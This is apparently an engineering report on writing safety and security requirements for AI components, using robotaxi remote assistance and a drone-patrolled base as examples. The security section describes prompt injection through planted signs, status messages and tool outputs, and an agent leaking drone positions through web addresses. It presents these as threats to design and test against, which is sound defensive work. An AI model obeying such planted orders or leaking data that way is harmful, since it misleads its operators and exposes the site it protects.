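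A person can also make the right decision too late. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example in which a drone fleet controller proposes a plan that an operator has to approve. The controller updates the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one, and by the time the approval comes, the plan no longer serves the mission. If the operator needs 60 seconds to review a plan and a new one arrives every 45 seconds, every approval will be out of date.

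In San Francisco, the wait for a free worker clearly mattered far more than a quarter of a second of network delay, but the public debate about robotaxis has paid more attention to network delay. The companies that gave figures to Markey's office reported average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. His report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous to drive a car remotely, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. His letter also asked how long a car waits before a person begins to help, but the report gives only network delays.

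Alarm overload can cause harm even when the operator has time to look at every alert. Suppose the sensors at the fence examine 1,000 movements a night and wrongly flag 1 percent of them, and one real intruder comes each month. The operator would see about 300 false alerts for every real one. Most people would probably start to expect every alert to be a deer, and might give a blurred image of a real intruder the same two-second look. Making the sensors more sensitive could lead to more missed intruders, because the operator would see more false alerts and get used to dismissing them.

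### Can people still do the job by hand?

A manual fallback also depends on skills that people may lose once a machine does the work. The most recent figures come from industrial plants, whose control systems are not necessarily AI. In an annual survey of industrial security by SANS (2026), a cybersecurity training and research company, only 15 percent of respondents said they could fully sustain critical operations by hand for more than 48 hours. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) both took the figure from this survey, so they are not independent evidence.

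SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their plants could produce safely in manual mode, without the central software that normally controls them. Besides the 15 percent who said they could, 34 percent said they were partially capable and 40 percent, the largest group, did not know. The survey records what people believe about their own plants, so it does not show that 85 percent of plants would shut down. For anyone who relies on a manual fallback, the number who did not know may be the more worrying result.

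Security chiefs were far more confident. All who answered expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over its ordinary IT systems, 38 percent indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 percent temporarily by hand. The two groups may disagree less than it seems, since they answered different questions and "temporarily" could mean less than 48 hours. SANS also had a smaller sample of chiefs. But their confidence is based on little testing, as only 14 percent reported routine technical tests. Only 58 percent said their exercises require plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to run the plant by hand.

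A further 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create a severe risk. The base has an even more basic problem, because one person supervises the whole swarm and could probably fly only one drone by hand, even with good training. A realistic manual fallback would be guards walking the fence, and the base would need to know how many it could call in at 3 am.

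### Analysing a team that shares control

Ordinary STPA examines one controller's command at a time. This is awkward when a person and a machine share a job, because whether one of them has made a mistake can depend on what the other is doing. For example, the drone agent's failure to keep a drone on the north fence does no harm if the operator is already holding one there.

Kopeikin and colleagues extend STPA to such teams. They first draw a control structure that includes nine features of teamwork. For instance, controllers may share authority, transfer it to one another, or join and leave the team. One may give commands while another watches the results. Controllers also need compatible understandings of the situation, which Kopeikin and colleagues call cognitive alignment.

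The analyst then looks for unsafe combinations of commands. Suppose the agent and the operator can each give or withhold two commands, "stay on the north fence" and "investigate", which makes 2⁴, or 16, combinations. In one unsafe combination, both order drones to investigate and neither orders a drone to stay. The analyst also checks the order in which commands start and end. If the agent stops directing a drone before the operator starts, nobody directs it during the gap.

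The number of combinations grows quickly. With three controllers and three commands each, there are 2⁹, or 512, combinations before the analyst considers timing. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm that keeps the number manageable and automates part of the search. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe combination could occur, looking first at how each controller makes decisions and then at the nine features of teamwork. For example, the agent might hand over a drone while the operator is reading another alert, so that each believes the other is in charge.

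In the blackout, a car that waited for confirmation was following its design, and a worker who was busy with another car was doing the job properly. The situation became unsafe when the car did not cross, nobody answered it, and an ambulance or fire engine was behind it. An analyst who wrote down this combination before the event would have had to ask what the car does when every worker is busy. That question is easy to think of in hindsight, and the method might not have led anyone to it in time.

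The evidence for the extended method is promising but limited. Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied it to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. But this was a single case, analysed by the method's developer, and a second analysis of any system would probably find something new. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies a related extension of STPA to multi-drone missions run by Norway's defence research establishment. Observers there recorded poor communication, unclear roles, and operators and autonomous agents working towards different goals. These are real problems for a base with a swarm, even if the evidence for the method is limited.

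Designers are also planning more complex teams than those now in use. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature and found more complex teamwork in systems not yet in use, though they caution that their sample does not represent all systems. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) argues that making such teams safe in new kinds of electric aircraft will require relevant, reproducible research.

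### Requirements on the human fallback

A requirement on a human fallback has to cover at least its capacity, its response time and the information people receive. "A remote worker shall be available" is not a useful requirement, because it would have been met in San Francisco at 5:30 pm. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

A capacity requirement for the robotaxis could be: "When 829 cars each request help after every 5 minutes of driving, for two hours, the remote assistance service shall keep the number of cars waiting for a worker at 10 or fewer." The company could test this without blocking a street, by sending recorded requests to the workers on duty on an ordinary evening. At 60 seconds per request, 70 workers could keep up with at most 420 cars, so they would fall well short. The company could hire more workers, make each request quicker to handle, design the cars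 to ask less often, or put fewer cars on the road whenever signals start to fail. A fixed ratio of workers to cars would be easier to inspect but would soon be out of date if the cars learned to handle more situations themselves.

A response-time requirement should also cover what happens when nobody responds. It could read, "If no worker has answered a request within 30 seconds, the car shall leave all traffic lanes and intersections within a further 60 seconds, without help." Testers could check this on a closed course by leaving requests unanswered. Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, describes a similar rule in its reply to Markey. If a remote worker does not answer, for whatever reason, the truck must remain safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

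This is harder in a city. Markey's office points out that such a rule depends on the vehicle being able to get off the road without advice, and a car in gridlock may have nowhere to go. The test should therefore include congested streets. A car that cannot pass it may have to request advice a block earlier, while it can still turn away from the intersection. The company would also need a deadline for answering calls from fire and ambulance crews, since a car that follows the rule can still block their way.

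For the drones, a requirement on information could be: "Before the operator approves an order to investigate, the display shall show which stretch of fence the drone will leave unwatched, for how long, and how old the latest image of it is. In a test, at least 9 in 10 trained operators shall name the unwatched stretch correctly within 10 seconds." Without the test, a supplier could meet the requirement by putting the information in small print at the bottom of the screen. The base should run the test near the end of a night shift, with other alerts arriving, because a fresh operator with only one alert to read would probably pass with almost any display.

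## How is a safety requirement written for a component that learns?

A safety requirement for a component that learns has to state how often the component may be wrong, in which conditions, how quickly it must respond, and what the rest of the system does when the component has low confidence in its output. Engineers seldom set an allowed error rate for ordinary software because they expect to find and fix its mistakes, but a learned component will always make some. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and that engineers have to design the rest of the system to account for this.

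### From "detect every obstacle" to a usable requirement

Suppose each drone carries an obstacle detector, a second vision model that looks for trees, poles, cables and buildings in the drone's path. The base could not use the requirement "The detector shall detect every obstacle". It does not define an obstacle, so it is unclear whether a falling leaf counts. A detector that reports a tree only when it is one metre away would comply, and so would one that reports an obstacle in every image, which would keep the drones on the ground. Every real detector eventually misses something, so the base would have to reject all of them or stop enforcing the requirement.

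A usable version, with invented numbers, might read:

"The detector shall report any stationary object at least 2 centimetres thick within 0.5 seconds of the object coming within 30 metres in the drone's path. It shall miss, or report late, at most 1 in 1,000 such objects, and shall give at most one false report per flight hour. These requirements apply in winds up to 40 kilometres an hour, with visibility of at least 200 metres and no falling snow, and at drone speeds up to 10 metres a second. When the detector estimates a 1 to 50 percent chance that an object is in the path, or when conditions go outside these limits, the drone shall slow to 3 metres a second within 2 seconds and alert the operator."

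A real specification would probably split this requirement into several, so that testers could pass or fail each one. Writing it out also shows that it doesn't cover the very thin wires the Red team proposed in the wargame. They fall below the 2-centimetre limit, so the base has to deal with them in some other way.

The half-second limit comes from the drone's stopping distance. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and decelerates at 4 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 4), or 12.5 metres, to stop. To stop 5 metres short of a tree, it must start braking 17.5 metres away. The tree comes into range at 30 metres, so the drone can fly another 12.5 metres, which takes 1.25 seconds, before it must brake. If the flight control system needs a quarter of a second, one second remains. The base can give the detector half a second and keep the other half for a backup that acts when the detector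 reports nothing.

Slowing down gives the drone time to look again. At 3 metres a second it can stop in just over a metre, so it has nearly 8 seconds to react instead of 1.25. The National Academies recommend combining caution and further sensing in this way whenever a component is uncertain. In their example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slows down and moves closer, and at night it may also turn up its headlights.

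This response works only if the detector's confidence is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. If the detector gives 10,000 images a 1 percent chance of containing an obstacle, about 100 of them should contain one. If 500 do, the detector is overconfident, and the drones will fly at full speed towards obstacles that should have slowed them. According to the National Academies, calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must resemble what the component will meet in service.

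### Stating the operating domain

The wind, visibility, snow and speed limits form the detector's operating domain, the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. An error rate is meaningful only for a given operating domain, because a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles on clear days may miss 1 in 20 in fog.

The drones also need a way to detect when they have left the domain. The National Academies suggest a separate detector for this, but warn that if it relies on machine learning, its own errors can threaten safety. Its designers try to train it on examples of everything just outside the domain, then set the threshold to catch nearly all departures without too many false alarms. The base could avoid some of this difficulty by defining the domain with conditions that simple instruments can measure, such as wind and visibility, which a weather mast can report reliably. Smoke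 drifting across one corner of the fence is harder to detect, because the mast may be in clear air.

In a system of systems, the domain should also cover what other organisations supply. If the supplier tested the detector only with version 4.2 of the camera software, the domain should list that version alongside the wind limit. A camera software update would then take the drones outside the domain until someone repeated the tests, and staff at the base would at least know to look for a change in performance.

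A drone can meet something new without leaving its domain, such as a tethered balloon that a neighbour might put up on a calm, clear day. The National Academies therefore recommend that each learned component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. The detector will not be perfect either, because a neural network learns only the features that its training task requires, and a new object may differ from familiar ones in other features. Specifying the training data is difficult too. Once engineers have pictures of balloons, they will usually want to train the obstacle detector on them, and then balloons are no longer novel. One solution is to keep some kinds of object out of training and test whether the novelty detector flags them.

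The National Academies also call for an "outer loop", in which engineers collect data on each novelty, retrain the component and change how the system responds. The base needs someone to be responsible for this loop. If the drones keep flagging balloons and nobody sends the images to the supplier, the alarms will continue and the detector won't improve.

### Deriving the numbers from the top down

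The figure of 1 in 1,000 should come from the losses that the base wants to prevent. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the stakeholders accept at most one collision per million flight hours, and a drone encounters an obstacle in its path once every ten hours. In a million hours, the drones encounter 100,000 obstacles. A detector that misses one in 1,000 misses 100 of them.

Only one of those 100 may end in a collision, so a runtime monitor has to catch the other 99. A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks an AI component in operation and can override it or switch it off. It may miss at most one in 100 of the obstacles that the detector missed.

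In symbols, let r be the collision limit per hour, e the number of encounters per hour, d the fraction of obstacles that the detector misses, and m the fraction of those misses that the monitor misses too. Then r = e × d × m, and

m = r / (e × d) = 0.000001 / (0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01.

The calculation assumes that a drone hits everything that both parts miss. In practice some drones would pass to one side, but the base has no good way of knowing how many, so it makes sense to assume that none would.

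The stakeholders choose the collision limit. Ten drones flying around the clock log 87,600 hours a year, so the limit allows this base about one collision every 11 years. At that rate, a hundred such bases would have nearly nine a year, and someone responsible for all of them might want a stricter limit.

The base can also relax the requirement on the monitor by reducing encounters. If the agent keeps the drones on surveyed routes and encounters fall to 0.02 an hour, the monitor can be allowed to miss one in 20 instead of one in 100. Restricting the routes could cost much less than a better monitor. But the encounter rate is the number the base controls least. If a construction firm next door puts up cranes and the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 an hour, the expected number of collisions rises fivefold, even though the drones have not changed. The base should record the rate as an assumption,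 count encounters in service, and repeat the calculation when the count changes.

### What the monitor must catch

For the drones, the monitor could be a small forward-facing radar with a fixed rule that the drone brakes for any object within 25 metres that the detector has not reported. Even this simple device needs its own requirements. If the radar is broken for 1 percent of flight time and the drones keep flying, the breakdowns alone use up its allowance of one miss in 100. The drones should therefore slow down and return whenever the radar fails. The base also needs a limit on unnecessary stops, because an operator whose drones brake for every rain shower may eventually switch the radar off.

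The weak premise in the derivation is that the monitor works as well on obstacles the detector missed as on obstacles in general. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 obstacles are cables just over 2 centimetres thick, which are hard for both a camera and a radar to pick up. The detector misses 90 of the cables and 10 of the other 99,000 obstacles, so it meets its limit of one in 1,000. The monitor misses half the cables and about one in 200 of everything else, so its supplier could truthfully report an overall miss rate of one in 100. But the monitor would miss about 45 of the 90 cables that the detector missed, and the drones would have about 45 collisions in a million hours instead of one.

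In the example, the misses overlap only because some obstacles are difficult for both the camera and the radar. Neither part has to break, they share no software, power supply or other common cause of failure, and whether the radar misses a particular cable does not depend on whether the camera missed it. The requirement should therefore be "Of the obstacles that the detector misses or reports late, the monitor shall miss no more than 1 in 100." A supplier given only "The monitor shall miss no more than 1 in 100 obstacles" could meet it and leave the base with 45 times as many collisions as it planned for.

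Averages cause a similar problem within the detector. Suppose it misses 1 in 60 obstacles in rain and 1 in 6,000 in dry weather. If 5 percent of encounters in a typical year happen in rain, it misses about 1 in 1,000 over the year. In a wet month when half the encounters happen in rain, it misses about 1 in 120. The National Academies point out that learning methods tend to produce this pattern because they keep the average error low by doing worse on rare cases. The Academies recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting an error rate for each, with stricter limits where a mistake would do more harm.

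### How many trials are enough?

Testing can show that an error rate is low, but it takes many trials. If a detector misses each obstacle with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. After n trials without a miss, the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. About 3,000 trials without a miss therefore support the claim that the detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 obstacles.

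The supplier would want a detector that misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, because one that misses exactly that many has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss. To have a 90 percent chance, it would have to miss only about 1 in 28,000. The base could allow one miss during the test, but it would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

The same rule applies to hours of flight. To show that collisions happen no more than once per million hours, the drones would have to fly three million hours without a collision. Ten drones flying day and night would need 34 years to do that, and the base would have replaced the detector many times by then. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the supplier retrains the model.

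If the base splits the collision limit between the detector and the monitor, it needs 3,000 trials of the detector and 300 of the monitor, and the monitor's trials must be on obstacles that the detector missed. In ordinary flight, the detector would have to encounter about 300,000 obstacles to miss 300, which at 0.1 encounters an hour again takes three million hours. The split saves time only if the base can justify treating the two sets of misses as independent, or if it can produce difficult obstacles on purpose.

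It is better to produce the misses on purpose. The detector in the example misses 9 percent of cables, so about 3,300 flights towards cables at a test site would give 300 misses. The base would probably find the problem much sooner, since the monitor would fail to catch about half of the first few misses. But testers can stage only the difficulties they have thought of.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials represent real use. Three thousand images of the same tree from one flight amount to little more than one trial. A simulator can produce millions of trials, but the National Academies warn that performance may drop when a component moves from simulated to real conditions. They also find that some assumptions cannot be checked before a system enters service, especially that the novelties used in testing resemble those the system will meet later. For example, if nobody thinks to include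 balloons in the tests, even a million trials will not show how the detector handles them.

### Carrying a hazard down to the training data

A supplier given only an error rate knows what a detector must achieve but not how to build one that achieves it. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), published in 2021 by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, sets out the steps in between. It starts with a safety requirement from a hazard analysis and carries it through six stages: scoping, component requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers record why they believe they have met the requirement, and these records later become part of an assurance case.

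For the obstacle detector, the requirements might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A drone flies too close to an object or to the ground (to be prevented) |
| Whole drone | At most one collision per million flight hours |
| Detector | Misses or reports late at most 1 in 1,000 obstacles in the operating domain |
| Data | At least 5,000 training images of cables, spread over all the light and weather in the operating domain, with at most 1 in 500 labels wrong |
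| Model | Stays within the detector's limit when testers replace the background of the images |
| Deployment | Answers within 0.5 seconds on the drone's own computer, in the compressed form that the drone will carry |

The data requirement matters more than it would for ordinary software, because the training images are in effect the specification. The National Academies therefore recommend stating how much data a component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. Engineers estimate the amount by training the model on progressively larger sets of images and plotting how its accuracy improves. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 250 obstacles after training on 50,000 images, and its miss rate halves each time the supplier quadruples the data. Reaching 1 in 1,000 would take 800,000 images. If that costs too much, the supplier could stop at 200,000 images and a miss rate of 1 in 500,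 but the monitor would then have to catch all but 1 in 200 of the obstacles the detector missed.

The model requirement guards against the component learning shortcuts. The National Academies describe a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. An obstacle detector could similarly learn to find cables by looking for the pylons at either end, and then miss a cable strung between two trees. Test images that also showed pylons would not reveal this flaw. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the test data, and suggest having several teams write the requirements independently to see whether the results agree.

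AMLAS does not find hazards, so if the base's engineers never thought of a decoy that draws a drone away from the fence, the method will not add it. In a system of systems, the levels may also belong to different organisations. The table still shows the base what to ask each organisation for, even where the base has no authority to require it.

### Where the standards stand

Functional-safety standards set out how to develop the electronics and software that people's safety depends on. Most assume that people write the design and can trace the code back to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) notes that engineers cannot directly trace a trained model in this way. Committees in several industries are working on standards for trained models, but none has yet finished a full one.

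Standards for road vehicles are furthest along. In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) as a publicly available specification, which it can issue sooner than a full standard. The specification covers the development and deployment of AI in mass-produced vehicles, including deriving safety requirements, judging data quality, and providing evidence for an overall safety argument. It addresses harm caused by faulty hardware, development errors, or AI output that is not good enough. ISO has already marked it for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered projects for two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and *Part 2* on general requirements.

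The 2024 document only partly covers systems of systems. It includes interactions between a car's AI and AI outside the car, such as a roadside system that detects objects for it, but not the development of the outside AI. A robotaxi company that followed the document would have to consider what happens if a city's roadside detector is wrong. The city would have no matching duty, although ISO suggests using the document as a reference for outside systems that have no guidance of their own.

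The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series would apply across industries. BSI, the British standards body, says that existing general standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The series deals with three uses of AI, and the drones could involve all of them. AI can form part of a safety function, as in the obstacle detector. A conventional safety function can guard a system that uses AI, as the radar does. Engineers can also use AI to design or check a safety function, such as by having a language model draft the hazard analysis. The series is still in preparation. The comment period on the committee draft of its worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

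Aviation has taken the most cautious approach. In 2019 the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to produce ARP6983/ED-324, which covers both aircraft and air traffic control. The draft treats one or more models, together with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". Engineers set requirements for performance and data quality at the system level, and the constituent has to meet them. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

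The first issue will apply only to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will cover parts no higher than development assurance level C, on aviation's scale from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure has no effect on safety). The limit at level C is consistent with the National Academies' finding that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, because they discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

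AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and is now reviewing the comments. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation.

The base could probably use the aviation document for its obstacle detector if the supplier freezes the model before delivery and a missed obstacle is unlikely to kill anyone. It could not use the document for a vision model that keeps learning from the base's own footage. The document almost certainly does not cover the drone agent either, because developers do not train language models only on labelled examples. If a falling drone could kill someone, the detector might need a level above C. Aviation practice sometimes allows a lower level for a part when an independent part can catch its failures, but the base would then have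 to show that the radar does not miss the same cables as the camera.

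## What must security requirements cover, and when do they conflict with safety?

Security requirements for an AI component must cover what it may read, what it may command, whose instructions it may act on, and what the system records about it. They conflict with safety requirements when a measure that stops an attacker also stops or delays someone who has to prevent an accident.

### Trust boundaries

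A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different amounts of trust. Engineers can mark these boundaries on the control structure they have already drawn. The drone system has one between the cameras and the agent, because anyone outside the fence can affect what the cameras see. It has another between the agent and the tool server. Prompt injection can change the agent's requests, and an outside company may host the agent's language model, so the tool server should treat every request as if an attacker might have written it.

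A requirement should apply to a part on the trusted side of the boundary. "The agent shall not fly drones over neighbouring land" is a weak requirement because a deceived agent may do it anyway. The base should instead require the tool server to reject such orders, since the server is ordinary software that can compare coordinates with a map.

A short set of requirements for the agent and the tool server might look like this, with invented numbers.

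| Subject | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent's account shall give access only to the mission, drone positions, battery levels and detections. | Use the agent's account to request every file and function at the base. Everything else on the network refuses. |
| Commands | The tool server shall reject any order that takes a drone more than 20 metres beyond the fence, or away from a stretch that no other sensor covers. | Send 1,000 orders straight to the tool server, half of them just outside a limit. It rejects those 500 and no others. |
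| Instructions | The tool server shall accept a new mission only with a one-time code from the operator's console. | Plant false orders on signs, in status messages and in tool outputs. The mission stays the same. |
| Records | The tool server shall log every request and result under an identity that only the agent uses. The agent shall have no means of changing the log. | After an hour's flight, someone who was not there works out who ordered each movement. An attempt to delete an entry from the agent's account fails. |
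| Withdrawal | The operator shall be able to cut off the agent's access within 5 seconds, without the agent's help. | Cut it off while the agent is sending orders. None gets through after 5 seconds. |

The testers send orders directly to the tool server because a well-behaved agent might never try anything forbidden, which would leave the limits untested.

The one-time code prevents a sign outside the fence from changing the mission, but the sign might still lead the agent to investigate something by the east fence, which is part of the mission. No rule about whose instructions the agent accepts can fully prevent this, because the agent has to act on what the cameras show. The limits on commands matter more because they apply whatever led the agent to act.

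Testing the agent's resistance is a poor substitute for those limits. Suppose the agent ignores all 300 planted instructions in a test. By the 3/n rule, this supports the claim that at most 1 in 100 similar instructions would work. If the true rate is 1 in 200, an intruder who can try 200 different instructions has about a 63 percent chance that at least one works.

Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the agent can read drone positions and fetch weather forecasts from a public website. It could leak the positions by including them in the address of a page it requests. The base should therefore check permissions in pairs, and here have a separate program fetch the forecasts.

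Designers can also start from published lists of security controls. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) has released guides that extend its general controls to language models, agents, and tool connections that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking models to software. The protocol guide covers tool access, accounts that belong to software rather than people, and records that an auditor can check.

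### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, has its own version of trust boundaries. Engineers divide a plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs. They then define conduits, the channels through which zones may communicate, and block all other communication between zones.

Suppose a power plant uses a model to predict when a generator will need repair. Engineers could put the generator's controllers in one zone, its emergency shutdown system in another, and the model in a third. A one-way conduit would carry temperature and vibration readings from the controllers to the model, and no conduit would lead back. An attacker who took over the model could give the maintenance staff bad advice but could not change the generator's speed. If the staff followed the advice and the generator overheated,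 the shutdown system would still work.

Scott Reynolds, a former president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a company following IEC 62443 should have "little risk from embedded AI", because the AI cannot communicate outside its zone unless engineers allow it. ("OT" is operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.) The article also cites an IBM study in which 13 percent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI, and 97 percent of those lacked proper access controls for it. This gives Reynolds some support, but the breaches were in business systems, and the article does not give the share of organisations without a breach that also lacked such controls.

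Reynolds seems to be right about the generator. The model only needs to read, so engineers can remove its ability to do anything else. But the drone agent's job is to give commands. Zoning would stop it from logging in to a neighbour's cameras if no conduit led there. However, the agent needs a conduit to the drones, and an order to chase a blanket by the east fence travels along it like any other order. If an outside company hosts the language model, the system also needs a conduit to the internet to carry mission data out and decisions back.

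IEC 62443 also covers accounts and permissions, but these would not stop a misled agent, because it is authorised to send flight orders. ExecutiveGov reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) now urges owners of operational technology in defence to adopt "zero trust", which assumes that attackers may already be inside the network and continuously verifies users, devices and communications. This would catch someone posing as the agent, but a misled agent would still pass every identity check.

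Other specialists in the Food Engineering article suggest measures that address legitimate access. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation recommends watching for unexpected changes, even from authenticated accounts. Mike Carr of Xona Systems recommends keeping AI tools away from production equipment and having a person approve any change they propose. For the drones, a person could approve each new mission but probably not every turn, so the tool server has to check the turns. Existing zoning therefore works well for AI that observes but is only a partial solution for an agent that acts.

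### The joint guidance on AI in industrial control

The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate published it with seven other agencies on 3 December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in operational technology, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

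The agencies place uses of AI on the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into levels.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pretrained models that detect anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
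| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflows, analysis of plant data |

The drone agent would be unusual by the standards of typical practice described in the table, though the table does not forbid it. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Directing aircraft is a supervisory job, closer to level 2 or 3.

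CISA and its partners warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can make up plausible but false information. At the base, the agent could choose which stretch of fence to inspect, but the flight control system should decide when a drone must brake or land. The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved. That advice is sound for a slow industrial process but harder to follow when one operator oversees a whole swarm and may not have time to approve orders before they go out of date.

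Much of the advice is about limiting what an AI system can reach. The agencies prefer to push data out of the control network, as in the generator example, rather than give the AI standing access to that network. They want logs to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. They also advise buyers to negotiate with vendors for details of any embedded AI, notice if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and the ability to switch AI features off.

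CISA and its partners recommend a failsafe that returns the system to conventional automation or manual control when its performance or safety crosses a set threshold. Operators should add the new ways the AI can fail, and how to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety procedures and incident plans. For the drones, the conventional automation could be a fixed patrol route stored in the flight control system. For example, if the tool server rejected more than 5 of the agent's last 100 orders, the drones would switch to that route and the operator would get an alert.

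### What NIST and the US Defense Department add

CISA's principles do not specify exactly which controls to install. NIST is writing "overlays" that select controls from its large security catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapt them for AI. An outline from NIST (2026) for predictive AI, such as the drones' vision model, applies least privilege to models and data pipelines as well as people, so that each has only the access its task needs. Proposed additions include event logging, fail-safe procedures, and accepting inputs only from trusted sources in approved formats. Restricting inputs this way has limited value for a camera, because an intruder can arrange the scene in front of even a fully trusted camera.

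The overlays are late. NIST first aimed to issue a draft for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, then moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. As of its 20 October 2026 update, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only a 2025 concept paper and the January outline. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies must use for AI under a September 2026 executive order.) The overlay for agents is the last of five planned volumes, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The overlays focus on protecting information and its users, so the base would still need a separate analysis of collisions and other physical harm.

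The Defense Department's guide is further along, with a second version dated 14 July 2025. It covers every AI system that the department operates or that a contractor operates for it. The department does not apply it retroactively to systems in service, but expects organisations to use it in their annual reviews of security controls, and during upgrades where feasible. The guide matches threats to controls and also covers protections that a model inherits from the computers it runs on. For instance, the vision model might rely on its server's encryption, so its developers need to know about weaknesses in that server.

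DoD also lets a system's owner depart from the standard controls if the owner records the departure in the security plan. The official who authorises the system then makes that decision knowing the risk, and the owner must track any unresolved risk until it is resolved. This procedure could be useful when a control conflicts with safety, because it makes a named person responsible for the decision. The guide does not cover zero trust or set performance expectations for AI.

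### Three conflicts between safety and security

One way to find conflicts is to compare every safety constraint with every security constraint and check whether any situation would make it impossible to satisfy both. Ten safety constraints and 12 security constraints give 120 pairs, which a mixed team could probably go through in a day or two. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier method by Pereira and colleagues that automates these checks by combining STPA with a NIST risk framework, but they object that it requires engineers to know the main risks at design time.

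A security requirement that locks out operators can conflict with a safety requirement. Suppose the drone console locks for 15 minutes after three wrong passwords, but the operator must be able to land every drone within 10 seconds when a crewed aircraft approaches. An operator who mistypes the password three times cannot meet the safety requirement if a helicopter approaches during the lockout. It is also unclear whether the lock improves security, because an attacker who can reach the login screen can lock out the operator by entering three wrong passwords.

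The two requirements concern different commands. The lock exists to stop strangers from steering the drones or watching the video, and an emergency landing involves neither. The base could resolve most of the conflict by installing a "land all" button in the control room that works without a password, sends its order straight to flight control, and alerts the guards. An intruder could use it to ground the patrol, but the guards would know at once. The base could test the button by locking the console, pressing the button, and timing the landing orders.

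Suppose the supplier finds a security flaw in the obstacle detector's software. The base's security policy requires critical patches within 7 days, but the detector's safety approval covers only the tested version. Repeating 3,000 obstacle trials on the patched version would take 30 days at 100 trials a day.

Many patches change the software around a model without changing the model's weights. For such a patch, engineers could run 10,000 stored images through the old and new versions. If every output matches and the answers still arrive within half a second, the base has good reason to shorten the trials. Every output needs to match because two versions with the same average accuracy could miss different obstacles. Meanwhile, the base could close the conduit an attacker would use to reach the flaw.

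Neither measure works if the flaw is in the model itself and an attacker can exploit it by showing something to the camera. The supplier would have to retrain the model, which would change its outputs, and the base cannot close the conduit from the camera without cutting off the detector's input. For the 23 days between the two deadlines, the base has to fly with a known flaw, fly with a patch it has not fully tested, or ground the drones. A joint analysis can add the better option of installing the patch and limiting the drones to 3 metres a second. But slower drones pass each stretch of fence less often, so someone still has to decide how much surveillance to give up.

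**Failing open or closed.** When a security check breaks down, a system that fails open lets everything through, and one that fails closed blocks everything. Suppose the tool server looks up every order in a permissions database, and the database crashes. If the server fails closed, the operator cannot recall a drone heading for a crane, but if it fails open, anyone who can reach the server can give orders.

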